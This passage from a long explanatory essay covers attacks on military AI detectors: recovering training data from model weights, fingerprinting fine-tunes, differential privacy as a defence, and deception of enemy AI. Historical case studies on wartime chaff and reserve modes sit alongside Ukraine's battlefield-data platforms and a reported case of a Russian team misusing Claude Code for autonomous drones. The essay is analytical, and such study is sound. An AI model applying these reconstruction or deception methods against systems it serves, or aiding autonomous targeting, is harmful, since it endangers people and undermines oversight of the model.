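If the opponent lacks the resources to fine-tune dozens of models, a simple formula can replace the small network, but this raises the average error to 8.6 points for BERT and 12.7 for GPT-2. In either case, the opponent needs labelled samples from the same source as the owner's data. Huang and colleagues could draw theirs from the same collections, but an army would have to gather its own pictures of each category, and these might not resemble the enemy's.

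A model's outputs and internal activity may reveal more about its training data than its weights do. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) tried to identify the subject on which a model had been fine-tuned, such as medicine or computer code. The accuracy was 64% using the model's outputs, 61% using its internal activity and 42% using summary statistics of the weight changes. The paper suggests that the 42% figure was probably due to its choice of statistics. An opponent who has the weights can run the model and use all three sources.

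### Recovering the pictures themselves

Exact reconstruction of images has progressed from toy problems to somewhat larger ones. The 2022 attack worked only on two-class models trained on at most 1,000 examples from unusually small starting weights. *Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* (2023) extended it to several classes, training sets ten times larger and ordinary starting weights, provided that the owner trained with weight decay, a common technique for keeping weights small.

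A rule of thumb for when the attack can work is to compare the number of unknowns with the number of equations. Each training picture contributes as many unknowns as it has values, and each weight supplies one equation. Iurada, Bombari and colleagues (2025), in *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)*, argue that recovering the whole training set becomes possible when there are many more weights than unknowns. They trained models to separate 50 CIFAR-10 frogs from 50 trucks, which makes 307,200 unknowns. With ten times as many weights, about 3 million, the attack recovered all 100 pictures. Some pictures can come out as negatives, with light and dark reversed, because for certain types of unit a picture and its negative fit equally well.

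This result rests on different assumptions from Refael and colleagues' finding of infinitely many false training sets, which it seems to contradict. Iurada and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how many training examples there are and how many numbers represent each one. Their theory covers only networks where just the last layer is trained, and it excludes ReLUs, though their experiments include them. The ambiguity may also be smaller in very wide networks, because two images are less likely to activate exactly the same units.

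Tansley and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every example can be approximately recovered from a wide enough network of the same simple type. Their guarantee assumes that the search finds the best possible solution, which it may not. They also show that the network can be narrower if the examples vary in only a few directions. In a test with 100 artificial examples of 60 values each, which varied in only 30 directions, their method needed about half the usual width. On sets of 10 and 100 CIFAR-10 pictures, the method gave reasonable results for networks of up to five layers, using only the last layer's weights for the reconstruction itself.

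By the same count, a realistic detector looks much harder to attack. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a model with 25 million weights would have enough equations for only about 166 such photographs, and fewer with the large surplus that Iurada and colleagues call for. A training set of 10,000 photographs would be far beyond this limit. However, real photographs have a lot of structure, so the count somewhat overstates the attacker's difficulty.

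*Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models Trained with Transfer Learning* (Oz, Yehudai and colleagues, 2024) is the closest thing to a realistic test on vision models. The researchers used photographs of that size and a common shortcut for developers with little data. A large public vision model converts each photograph into a list of 768 numbers, called an *embedding*, and the developer trains only a small classifier on the embeddings. The researchers trained each classifier on 100 photographs to separate animals from plants or one group of dishes from another. Nearly all the classifiers were over 95% accurate on new photographs.

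The attack first recovers embeddings from the small classifier, then searches for a picture that the public model would convert into each embedding. Many of the results clearly resembled particular training photographs, though the quality depended on which public model the owner had used. Working with embeddings reduces the unknowns from 15 million to 76,800, fewer than the classifier's roughly 385,000 weights. With 10,000 photographs, there would be 7.7 million unknowns, too many to recover from those weights.

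An attacker also has to work out which results are real. Each attack produced 25,000 to 50,000 candidate embeddings, and converting one into an image took half an hour on a graphics processor. Converting them all would have taken one processor 1.4 to 2.9 years. In their main experiments, the researchers chose the best candidates by comparing them with the real training set, which an attacker does not have. They then developed a method that groups similar candidates and converts one representative of each group. This method recovered recognisable training images without using the training set for comparison.

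### What an army would gain

No one appears to have published a test of these methods on a detector in military use. Such a detector would differ from the classifiers of Oz and colleagues in ways that mostly make its training data harder to recover. It has to locate objects as well as name them, its training set probably contains thousands of pictures, and the owner may have retrained the whole network several times. Owners also often round the weights so that a model will run on a small computer, which adds an error to $\Delta\theta$.

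The base model might be less of an obstacle. A developer in a hurry is likely to fine-tune a public detector, and an opponent may be able to identify it from the network's design. An exact match is not always necessary. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied language models fine-tuned for narrow purposes and found that comparing a model with an earlier version revealed its purpose about as well as comparing it with its immediate predecessor. If the developer trained a detector from scratch in simulation, there may be no public base model.

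An opponent with the weights can test any paint scheme on the model itself, which gives a better answer than a substitute training set could. Reconstructing the training data is more useful for deciding what to test, since there are too many possible disguises to try them all and a gap in the owner's data suggests where to start. It could also help predict the owner's next model, if that model is trained on much the same data plus some new examples.

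For these purposes, approximate reconstruction is easier than exact reconstruction, and its results are easier to check. The opponent can train a model on the substitute set and compare its answers with those of the owner's model. Exact reconstruction is harder to verify because a convincing picture of a truck may be an average of several trucks or may fit the weights by chance. Wynne similarly notes that an attacker who recovers images of cats and dogs from a classifier learns what sort of data the owner used, even if those images were never in the training set. In *Network Inversion for Training-Like Data Reconstruction*, Suhail and Sethi (2024) aim for this kind of result by training a generator to produce images like those a classifier learned from.

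### What the owner stands to lose

A model can expose the people and sources behind its training data as well as its own weak points. Tansley and colleagues give the example of an attacker recovering faces from a face recognition system. A single recovered photograph of a missile launcher could harm an intelligence agency if the angle or sharpness of the image showed that it came from a particular satellite or someone standing nearby.

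The attacker may already have most of the data. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (2022) considers an attacker who has the trained model and all but one of its training examples. The attacker trains many models, each with a different known example in place of the missing one, and uses them to train another network to reconstruct the missing example from a model's weights. In experiments, this recovered individual images from image classifiers. The assumption is extreme, but it is fairly close to the case where an owner adds a few secret photographs to a well-known public collection.

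Leaks can also reveal how the owner made the data. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) compares a fine-tuned language model's outputs with its base model's and exaggerates the difference, without using the weights. The method recovered facts that the researchers had planted and a fictional character they had not meant to include. The language model that wrote the training texts had repeatedly invented this character. Simulated images might have similar quirks, and an opponent who recognised the simulator could perhaps generate much the same training set.

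The US intelligence community took up the problem before the attacks on weights appeared. In December 2018 its research agency, IARPA, announced a programme called Secure, Assured, Intelligent Learning Systems (SAILS). The programme was concerned with model inversion and membership inference, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *IARPA seeks to apply trusted computing to artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2018). Its aim, according to Route Fifty's *IARPA seeks to plug privacy holes in AI* (2019), was models that would not reveal sensitive information even under these attacks. The threats IARPA described included attackers who see only a model's predictions, like those who collected Proofpoint's scores. In June 2019 Kegelmeyer, Wendt and Safta (2019) put weights at the top of a list of ways training data can leak, in a set of slides from Sandia National Laboratories titled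 *Machine Learning is a Leaky Black Box*.

The standard protection is *differential privacy*, which limits how much any single example can affect the result. Take two training sets, $D$ and $D'$, that are identical except that one of them contains an extra example. A training procedure $M$, which includes some randomness, is differentially private if for every set $S$ of possible models

$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon} \, P(M(D') \in S)$$

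and the same holds with $D$ and $D'$ exchanged. $P$ stands for probability, and $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of the guarantee. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, adding or removing one photograph can make any outcome at most about 10.5% more likely. With $\varepsilon = 1$, it can make an outcome 2.7 times as likely. An attacker who studies the model therefore learns little about whether a given photograph was in the training set, whatever else they know.

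Owners achieve this by adding random noise, which makes the model less accurate. Suppose the owner of the invented truck detector, which learns by counting, has 1,000 photographs of trucks, 600 of them with a Z. One photograph changes this count by at most 1, so noise drawn from a Laplace distribution with an average size of $1/\varepsilon$ satisfies the definition. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the average size is 10, so the count might come out as 590 or 610, and the share as 59% or 61%. The detector would work almost as well as before.

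Now suppose the owner has only 20 photographs of a new missile launcher, 12 of which show a distinctive antenna. The same noise could turn 12 into 2 or 22, which would make the share 10% or an impossible 110%. The owner would have to collect more photographs or accept a weaker guarantee. This problem is worst for rare, recently seen equipment, which is also likely to be what an agency most wants to keep secret. A real detector uses many counts, or many training steps, and needs more noise because the guarantee has to cover all of them.

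Preventing reconstruction may require less noise than preventing membership inference. The informed-adversary paper shows that, under mild conditions on what the attacker already knows, a large $\varepsilon$ can still prevent reconstruction as long as it grows more slowly than the number of values in an example. A photograph has so many values that a guarantee too weak to hide whether it was in the training data may still prevent its reconstruction. Some institutions have accepted the loss of accuracy that noise causes. According to eCampusOntario, the US Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census after investigating whether outsiders could reconstruct people's records from its published statistics.

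The definition covers one example at a time. If a secret launcher appears in 100 photographs, removing all of them can change the odds by a factor of up to $e^{100\varepsilon}$, which is about 22,000 when $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The owner would have to treat all 100 as a single example and add correspondingly more noise.

Differential privacy also doesn't hide general patterns, because a model must learn them to be useful. The noise in the truck detector hides whether any particular truck was in the training set, but not that about 60% of the trucks had a Z. An opponent needs only that percentage to decide whether to paint over the Z.

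## Chaff and wartime reserve modes: when to reveal a countermeasure

An opponent who has found a weak point in a system, through recovered training data or otherwise, must still decide when to exploit it. The first use gives the system's owner examples to learn from, and perhaps an idea to copy. Britain and Germany both faced this decision in the Second World War over *chaff*, strips of metal or metallised paper that aircraft drop to fill enemy radar screens with false echoes. The British called it "Window" and the Germans "Düppel". Both knew about it by 1942, and neither used it before July 1943.

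Radar operators of the time had learned to recognise a bomber by its echo, although the radars themselves contained no trained model. Germany is the owner in this case because it ran the radars that Britain wanted to fool.

### Strips that looked like bombers

A radar sends out radio waves and detects their reflections. A metal strip half as long as the radar's wavelength reflects much more strongly than its size would suggest. Germany's Würzburg radar, which directed guns, searchlights and for a time night fighters, had a wavelength of 53.6 centimetres, so strips used against it had to be about 27 centimetres long. The British could study the Würzburg closely because a raiding party had brought parts of one back from the French coast in February 1942.

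In *The Hinge of Fate* (1950), Winston Churchill traces chaff to a 1937 suggestion by his scientific adviser, Frederick Lindemann. The Air Force did not test it until early 1942. Joan Curran, who did much of the development, first tried it on a British radar and found the results "quite spectacular", according to IEEE AESS's *The History Column* (2020). The British radar stood in for the German one, as a copied spam filter stands in for the original.

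The British also knew that a German operator could, in principle, tell the strips' echoes from a bomber's by their speed, since the strips drift with the wind and a bomber flies at hundreds of miles an hour. Churchill and his advisers thought this would be very hard to do in the few minutes available.

### Why both sides waited

Britain's bomber crews wanted to use the strips at once, but Fighter Command, which defended Britain, wanted to keep them secret until it had a way to counter them. German scientists could understand and copy the device after picking up a single strip from a field, and British radar was just as vulnerable to it.

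Jack Furner, a bomber navigator in 1943, describes the dispute in the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 28* (2003). The doubters included a senior officer in Bomber Command, the Home Secretary and Lindemann, by then Lord Cherwell. Lindemann had suggested the strips but later argued against using them. Churchill mentions only Lindemann's part in promoting them.

In Germany, Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, had all papers on the subject impounded and forbade anyone to mention it, but some work on an antidote continued. The web page *Düppel considerations* summarises a German timetable from about December 1943. According to the timetable, the air ministry called for immediate action against the strips in October 1942, and in January 1943 a test centre recommended investigating a way to detect them by their speed. The timetable dates from after the Hamburg raids, when German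 officials had reason to show they had acted early, but it suggests that British secrecy was protecting much less than Fighter Command hoped.

By mid-1943 the case for waiting had weakened. Churchill met the heads of Bomber and Fighter Command on 22 June. They guessed that the Germans had already thought of the strips. Germany's bomber force was shrinking while Britain's attacks were growing, so Britain would gain more than it lost if both sides used them. The experts expected British bomber losses to fall by more than a third. According to Furner, Fighter Command also had evidence by then that a revised night-fighter radar could distinguish aircraft from strips. Those at the meeting agreed that the strips could be used once German imitation could no longer endanger the coming operations in Sicily.

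### Hamburg and the weeks after

Bomber Command first dropped the strips on the night of 24 July 1943, in a raid on Hamburg. Each aircraft released a bundle a minute, and 2,000 strips looked like one heavy bomber on a Würzburg radar. The historian Alfred Price calculated that the 700 or more bombers would have looked like 11,000. Searchlights waved aimlessly and the guns fired inaccurately. *POINTBLANK and Area Attacks*, a chapter of a British history of the wartime air force, quotes a German controller overheard crying out that he could not follow any hostile aircraft.

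The force lost 12 of its 791 bombers. At the earlier loss rate of about 5%, it would have lost about 40, so the strips may have saved 28 bombers and nearly 200 men that night. Over four raids on Hamburg, the British lost 87 aircraft from 3,095 sorties, or 2.8%. Thirty of those were lost on the last raid, when the bombers flew through severe thunderstorms.

The raids killed between 40,000 and 50,000 people in Hamburg, according to the New Zealand official history *Longer-range Attacks*. The strips were only one reason for the destruction. The city's river and position near the coast also made it easy to find on the bombers' own radar, and the incendiary bombs started a firestorm on the second raid.

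The table gives British losses on some of the raids that followed.

| Night | Target | Bombers sent | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24/25 July | Hamburg | 791 | 1.5% |
| 25/26 July | Essen | 705 | 3.7% |
| 17/18 August | Peenemünde | about 600 | 6.7% |
| 31 August | Berlin | 622 | 7.6% |
| 3/4 September | Berlin | 320 | 6.3% |

These targets differed in distance and defences, so the rise does not measure German adaptation alone. However, losses rose back above their old level within four weeks.

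The Germans first adapted by relying less on radar. In a tactic called Wild Boar, fighters gathered over the target and looked for bombers silhouetted against the fires and searchlights. The Government of Canada's *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After* quotes a German radar operator whose crew shot down two bombers over Berlin in late August: "Radar had nothing to do with our success that night". It also reports that on 31 August German aircraft dropped flares above the bombers so that fighters without radar could see them.

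German engineers next improved their radar. On 10 August, 17 days after the first raid, they demonstrated Würzlaus, a device that used the Doppler effect, the change in a radio wave's frequency when it bounces off something moving. On 11 September they demonstrated an improved version and a second device, Nürnberg, which detected the flicker that a propeller adds to an echo. Paper strips drift slowly and have no propeller, so dropping more of them could not easily fake either feature. The engineers could move fast partly because they had started work on the Doppler method before Hamburg.

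Churchill wrote that British losses never returned to their earlier level. This is hard to reconcile with Furner's figures for the campaign against Berlin from November 1943 to March 1944, in which Bomber Command lost about 600 aircraft in some 10,000 sorties, or 6%. But the strips were still worth dropping, since losses might have been even higher without them. On the Berlin raid of 31 August, stragglers outside the cloud of strips suffered the heaviest losses, and crews kept dropping the strips until the end of the war.

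German bombers used the strips against Britain in the winter and spring of 1943–44, when, as Churchill notes, their bombing effort was dying. They had more success in December 1943 at the Italian port of Bari, where the strips deceived Allied radar. Fighter Command's fear of imitation was therefore reasonable, although imitation did much less harm than it could have in 1941.

### Modes kept for wartime

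Armed forces now plan for this problem in peacetime. A *wartime reserve mode* is a setting or procedure that they hold back so that it will be unfamiliar to an enemy in war. A radar may have frequencies or pulse patterns that its crews never use in exercises, and radios, navigation aids and jammers can have similar reserves.

Armed forces constantly record one another's signals. Analysts label each recording with the type of radar that produced it, and a warning receiver on an aircraft compares incoming signals with the resulting library. The library serves as a training set, so a signal that nobody has recorded is out of distribution. The receiver may then give no warning or identify the wrong radar, and a jammer designed around the recorded signals may have little effect.

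Germany used a similar trick in 1940 with the radio beams that guided its bombers to British cities. The British detected the first system, Knickebein, in June, before the large-scale bombing began, and had a jamming organisation ready two months later. The designers of a second system, X-Gerät, expected the British to jam it too. Before a raid they switched on false beams early to give the British something to jam, and usually turned on the real ones only minutes before the leading bombers reached the target. Price learned this decades later from Hubert Langerfeld, the officer who had set up the beams.

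British intelligence thought its jamming of X-Gerät had worked, because the German unit's later raids did far less damage than its attack on Coventry in November 1940. When Price checked the unit's reports, he found only four occasions when jamming had been effective. He attributes the destruction of Coventry mainly to a full moon, clear weather, weak defences and old timbered buildings. The British had mistaken the Germans' ordinary bad luck for the effect of jamming, which is easy to do when the only evidence is that bombs missed.

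A signal that never appears in the enemy's records also goes untested in real conditions. Engineers can try a reserve mode in a shielded room or against their own receivers, but they cannot see how the enemy's equipment and operators react, and crews get little practice with it. The British jammer for X-Gerät had an undetected fault on the night of the Coventry raid. Its designers knew too little about X-Gerät and gave the jammer the 1,500-hertz tone used by Knickebein. X-Gerät used 2,000 hertz, so the German receivers filtered out the jamming. The British found the mistake only when they examined a captured receiver.

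The strips could have failed in a similar way, since the British had tested them only in secret trials. Camouflage against drones has the same problem. If an army leaves a new paint scheme in a warehouse, the scheme stays out of the enemy's training set, but the army may not find out that it stops working at a distance, as RAND's printed patterns did.

### Use or hold

A simple calculation sets out the choice. Suppose a countermeasure gains *b* each time its owner's enemy faces it, and works *k* times before the enemy adapts. The enemy may then copy it and do harm *c*. Using it now yields

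$$k \cdot b - c$$

The alternative is to save it for a later occasion, when the net gain would be *B*. If *q* is the chance that the enemy discovers the countermeasure or that it goes out of date first, holding it yields

$$(1 - q) \cdot B$$

With *b* = 2, *k* = 5 and *c* = 3, using it now yields 7. If *B* = 20 and *q* = 0.4, holding yields 12, so waiting is better. If *q* rises to 0.7, holding yields only 6, and immediate use is slightly better. They are equal at *q* = 0.65. The number of uses, *k*, depends on how long the enemy takes to retrain, so immediate use is worth more against an enemy that retrains slowly.

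Bomber losses allow a rough estimate for the chaff decision. The air minister told Parliament that Britain lost 276 bombers over Germany and northern Europe in June 1943 (Hansard, 1943). Cutting those losses by a third would have saved 92 bombers a month. If one use lasts a month and the Germans needed a month to adapt, *k* is 1 and *b* is 92. If German imitation would have done as much harm as the loss of 20 bombers, immediate use yields a net gain of 72. If there was an even chance that the Germans would have an antidote before a later campaign, waiting would have been justified only if that campaign offered a net gain of more than 144 bombers. This is over half of June's losses, so the calculation favours using the strips immediately.

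The model gives a different answer if imitation would have been more harmful. With *c* = 80, immediate use yields only 12, and any later gain above 24 bombers justifies waiting. The decision therefore depended heavily on the strength of the German bomber force, and Churchill wrote that nobody could be certain of this in the summer of 1943. He concluded that Britain had released the strips "at about the right time". The model can support his conclusion, but with a different guess at *c* it would support another date just as well.

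*The harm from imitation*, *c*, is also harder to define than the formula suggests. The Germans already knew how to make the strips but were holding them back for fear that Britain would use them too. British use taught them little, but it removed their reason for restraint. The British therefore needed to estimate only the extra harm that German strips would do because Britain had used them first, not all the harm they could do.

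Similarly, *q* should reflect the chance that the adversary finds a working antidote, or tactics that make radar less important, and not simply the chance of discovery. Germany had discovered the principle of chaff long before Hamburg and still could not cope with the first raid.

### What the calculation leaves out

The formula treats the enemy as someone who may discover the countermeasure but will not use it first. Let *r* be the chance that the enemy does so, spoiling the surprise and causing damage *D*. If this and the other ways of losing the countermeasure cannot both happen, holding yields

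$$(1 - q - r) \cdot B - r \cdot D$$

In the earlier example with *q* = 0.4, a 20% chance that the enemy goes first and causes damage of 10 reduces the value of holding from 12 to 6. Immediate use is worth 7, so it is now better. Each side may reason that the other is making the same calculation, which raises *r* and pushes both towards early use.

Britain and Germany nevertheless both held back chaff for more than a year, because each feared the other's reply. As Britain's bomber force grew and Germany's shrank, Germany came to have more to lose from its use, so by 1943 it had a better reason to wait than Britain did. Neither side could learn much from the other not using chaff, since an enemy saving a countermeasure looks the same as one who has never thought of it.

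The formula also has no term for the people who die during the wait. About a month passed between the June meeting and the first use. If the experts were right and losses continued at June's rate, the strips would have saved about 90 bombers during that month, with some 640 men aboard, though some of the men on lost bombers became prisoners. If the strips would have worked for only one month whenever Britain introduced them, the delay only changed which crews they saved. But they remained partly effective after the Germans adapted, so each month of delay permanently lost a month of that lasting benefit. If this benefit is *d* per month, waiting *n* months loses a further *n·d*. In the example with *q* = 0.4, holding becomes the worse choice once *n·d* exceeds 5.

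Even with this correction, the calculation counts only British losses. It doesn't include the harm to the people of Hamburg or the further bombing that surviving bombers could carry out.

A countermeasure may also be useful simply because the enemy knows about it. German crews told Price that they could usually hear the Knickebein beams through the British jamming. But they could tell from the jamming that the British knew where the beams were, and most refused to follow the beams over Britain for fear that night fighters would be waiting. Night fighters had tried waiting there, without success. An army that reveals a way to fool drones might similarly make the other side distrust software that still works most of the time.

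### Waiting for the right occasion

The simple version offers one later date, whereas a real commander decides again on every occasion. Robert Axelrod, a political scientist, addressed this problem in 1979 and returned to it for attacks on computer systems. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, imagine someone with a secret way into an enemy's computers. The value of using it, *s*, varies from year to year, and the attacker waits until it reaches a threshold *T*. *Persistence*, *P*, is the chance that the method still works next year if the attacker leaves it alone, and *stealth*, *S*, is the chance that it still works after being used. The value of the method is

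$$V = \frac{\Pr(s \ge T)\,G(T)}{1 - wP + \Pr(s \ge T)\,w(P - S)}$$

where *G(T)* is the average gain when the attacker acts, and *w* reduces the value of gains that come a year later.

Suppose a die roll sets the stakes each year, from 1 to 6, with *P* = 0.8, *S* = 0.4 and *w* = 0.9. The best policy is to act on a 3 or higher, which is worth 5.77, compared with 5.47 for acting every year and 2.94 for waiting for a 6. If the stakes instead double with each face, from 1 to 32, the best threshold rises to the fourth face, where the method is worth 20.3, compared with 19.2 at the third. Rare occasions with very high stakes therefore favour waiting, as do high persistence and low stealth.

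Chaff had almost no stealth, since strips covered the ground the next morning, and this favoured waiting. But its persistence was falling as German engineers worked on the antidote, which favoured early use. Bomber Command also chose a good occasion, with a large target that its new radar could find easily. At the same time, it introduced a new frequency for GEE, a navigation aid that the Germans had been jamming, and so gained a temporary benefit from both surprises.

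This model has no separate term for imitation, but Axelrod and Iliev discuss a related problem in the case of Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged equipment at an Iranian nuclear plant and went undetected for 17 months. They argue that its makers should have considered the harm of breaking a precedent against using cyberattacks for industrial sabotage, and may have given this too little weight because they did not expect the code to escape.

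Even with better calculations, planners would still have to predict the enemy. Axelrod (1979) warns in *The rational timing of surprise* that leaders may become overconfident about their opponents just when the stakes are large. He also suggests that better technology for observing an enemy may increase the potential for deception.

### Decoys in Chinese military writing

China's armed forces are preparing to deceive enemy AI, according to Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive*. In a night exercise at Zhurihe, in the Gobi Desert, one side set out decoy guns and imitated the signatures of real units. The other side's AI-assisted targeting directed fire at the decoys, and the firing revealed where that side's own guns were. By the time the exercise stopped, the side that had fired on the decoys had lost more than half of its fire units.

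In May 2025 the military newspaper PLA Daily described attacks on an enemy AI's data, algorithms and computing power. The attacks on data are closest to chaff. Coatings and transmitters would make a vehicle resemble another type to cameras, radar and heat sensors, perhaps even in how its engine vibrates. Other methods would insert corrupted examples into the enemy's data or flood its computers with false signals.

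This is good evidence of what Chinese planners want to do, but weaker evidence of what would work. An exercise commander can choose conditions that suit the decoys, and the account gives no figures for how often the software mistook a decoy for a gun. The other side's commanders may also have trusted their software too much. PLA Daily itself warns against this and recommends adding deception to simulations so that Chinese officers learn when to overrule their own AI.

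Exercises and sales also give foreign armies examples of decoys. A Chinese company, JX Gauss, advertises inflatable, full-size decoys of radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts. Foreign analysts can add pictures of these to a training set, and satellites can photograph decoys on a desert range. To keep its most valuable signatures secret, China would have to leave them out of both advertisements and desert exercises, and would then know less about how well they work.

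## Ukraine's battlefield data: sharing it with allies and losing it to scraping

An army that keeps its training data to itself loses the help of outside engineers. Ukraine has filmed Russian forces from drones throughout the war. In 2026 it let Ukrainian companies, and then British ones, train models on part of that footage. That same year, a team in Russia trained a targeting model on Ukrainian combat footage.

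### Dataroom and Avengers Labs

Ukraine runs two platforms for this purpose. Brave1 Dataroom opened in January 2026 to help developers build interceptor drones, which find and destroy other drones in the air. It holds ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets, especially the Shahed, a long-range attack drone. The American company Palantir supplied the software, and developers have to pass a security check before they get access, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*. Gosselin-Malo (2026) reported in *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* that only Ukrainian companies could apply, mainly because the data were sensitive.

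Avengers Labs, which British announcements call Avengers AI Labs, also covers targets on the ground. Its labelled images show tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and drones. Most come from DELTA, the Ukrainian army's battle-management system. *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, reports that a detector trained on this data processes over 100,000 drone video streams a month and finds 70% of all enemy targets. Russia would most like to know what the missed targets have in common. The true share found may be lower than 70%, because nobody can count the targets that both people and software missed. The ministry gave no false-alarm rate.

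The Ukrainian cabinet opened the platform to Ukrainian companies and foreign partners in March 2026. According to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026), allies and companies had been asking for the data because models need it to learn how people and machines look and behave in battle. UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI* describes videos of soldiers jumping and drivers swerving to avoid drones. Companies cannot get access if their owners or managers have ties to Russia, or if they do business there, are under sanctions or operate in occupied territory.

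Ukraine had given allies combat data before, but Britain was the first foreign country it let use the training platform itself, according to Livingstone's *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (2026). Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, signed a declaration in Kyiv on 24 August. A month later the British defence ministry invited companies to compete for up to 12 places. LB.ua's *Британські оборонні компанії отримають доступ до української ШІ-платформи Avengers Labs* (2026) gives Ukraine's terms. The companies train and test their models inside a protected environment and cannot open the dataset directly or download it. Ukraine carries out export-control checks before it lets them in, removes identifying details from the data, and releases the data after a delay.

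### What the figures count

Several large numbers appear in reports about Ukrainian data, and they refer to different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Over 100 companies | Ukrainian companies with access to Brave1 Dataroom |
| Over 30 companies | Ukrainian companies training models on Avengers Labs |
| Up to 12 companies | British companies that may join Avengers Labs |
| Over 5 million frames | Labelled images in Avengers Labs |
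| Over 6 million detections | Objects detected in the Avengers Labs data |
| 500,000 hours | Drone footage in a separate American dataset |

The first figure comes from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* and covers only Ukrainian companies. The figure of 6 million comes from the UK Ministry of Defence's *British companies to access prized Ukraine data to develop AI drone swarms*. It is a count of detections rather than separate objects, so a tank that stays in view for ten seconds at 30 frames per second could account for 300 of them.

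When the cabinet opened the platform, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield* described millions of frames from tens of thousands of combat flights. With 5 million frames, that is between 50 and 500 per flight. Frames from one flight tend to show the same field in the same weather, so the dataset's variety depends more on the number of flights than on the number of frames.

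The 500,000 hours belong to a commercial project by the American company Enabled Intelligence. In June 2026, *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage'* (Hale, 2026) reported that the company was set to use the footage to train AI for drones. In a later CNA commentary, *Russian team ‘misused’ Claude AI to train a killer drone* (2026), John Heckman, a doctoral candidate at Brock University in Canada, cites the company as saying that it had already packaged the footage into a dataset, which was sold for military AI training.

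At 30 frames per second, 500,000 hours of video contain 54 billion frames, far more than 5 million, which would fill only about 46 hours. But most frames of a drone flight show empty ground, and somebody has to find and label the useful ones.

### What one more company adds

More developers can produce more models, and Ukraine has some evidence that this works. LB.ua reports that three products built with Avengers Labs are in use on the battlefield, but it does not report how well they perform. The British competition is for models that keep drone swarms working when radio links or satellite navigation fail, and Ukraine faces these failures too.

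A new company does not add new footage, however, unless its country also contributes some. A detector trained only on footage of Ukrainian fields could fail at sea or in a desert for the same reason that the cow classifiers failed on beaches. Footage from other climates and cameras might therefore improve the models more than having another company work on the same footage.

Each company is also another place for Russian spies to look. Suppose every company has a 1% chance per year of losing something important, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* companies does so is

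$$1 - 0.99^n$$

If each company with access had an independent 1% chance of leaking the data, the chance of at least one leak would be 26% for the 30 Ukrainian companies and 34% once 12 British ones joined them. The 1% is an invented figure, used to illustrate how quickly small risks add up.

The ban on downloads protects the pictures, which may not be what Russia needs most. Most of the ground targets are Russian, and Russia can photograph its own tanks. It would learn more from a list of the target classes, with the number of examples of each, the date of the newest ones, and the test results for each class. That list would show which vehicles and paint schemes barely appear in the training data for Ukraine's models. It would fit on a page, and developers need much of the same information to improve a model.

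One loss could affect many products, because the companies train on the same data and their models probably share its gaps. Gupta and colleagues found that pictures altered to fool one network often fooled others almost as well if they had the same training data. A paint scheme that exploits a gap in the data could fool drones from several manufacturers.

Britain would share the problem. A defence source quoted in Rozouvan (2026), *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*, confirms that Britain may use the data for its own targeting. In the UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent*, the two countries also plan to share the results with trusted allies by mutual agreement. The declaration is not legally binding, so protection of the data depends on national law and on the terms Ukraine sets for each company. The UK government's *New partnership set to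 see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* describes a use for Ukrainian data beyond drones, a pilot project that turns buried fibre-optic cables into sensors to help guard a British defence site against protesters and spies. The government suggests the sensors could later protect civilian sites such as airports and railways.

The delay protects soldiers, because old footage does not reveal where they are now, but it also keeps new Russian camouflage out of the training set. Suppose again that Russia changes its paint every 30 days and a company needs seven days to retrain. In the simple model used for the zebra stripes, each pattern works for seven days out of 30, or 23% of the time. If the company receives its pictures 14 days late, the pattern works for 21 days, or 70% of the time. Ukraine has not published the length of the delay, which may not apply to its own engineers.

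### Thefts and leaks

Neither the official announcements nor Livingstone's account of the British deal mentions a leak from either platform. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because Ukraine would have reason to conceal a leak and Russia would have even more reason to do so.

Russian hackers have been looking for similar material. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by the American AI company Anthropic, describes how various groups misused its Claude models. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. The hackers spent several days working out the system's design, parts and suppliers, and also found details of an unannounced product.

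Anthropic does not name the manufacturer or connect it to the Ukrainian platforms. A development kit may show what type of network a product uses, although it is not a training set. In the experiment with stars and moons, an opponent with a perfect copy of the pictures still lacked this information. The hackers targeted private companies as well as governments, so Ukraine's security also depends on the companies that use its data.

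### A Russian model trained on Ukrainian footage

Anthropic's report also describes a team in Russia that began using Claude Code, a tool that writes and tests software, in mid-May 2026 to develop a swarm of first-person-view attack drones. The team trained an image classifier on what Anthropic calls "scraped Ukrainian combat footage". Scraping usually means using software to copy material from websites in bulk. The team divided targets into "enemy" and "friendly" and told the system to spare Russian equipment. Its target classes included "person", whereas the software on the Molniyas looked for objects such as propane tanks. The team designed the drones to select a target and detonate without a human decision.

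Anthropic could see the team's work with Claude, so its report is good evidence of what they were trying to build. The team wrote the software, ran simulations and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards. Their usual demonstration target was a point in Ukraine's Donetsk region. Anthropic does not describe a flight or say how accurate the classifier was, so the case does not show that the team had a working weapon. Anthropic judged them to be a small group of freelancers, not a state body. The team claimed funding from Russia's defence ministry and two other official sources, but Anthropic could not confirm this. Anthropic banned their accounts.

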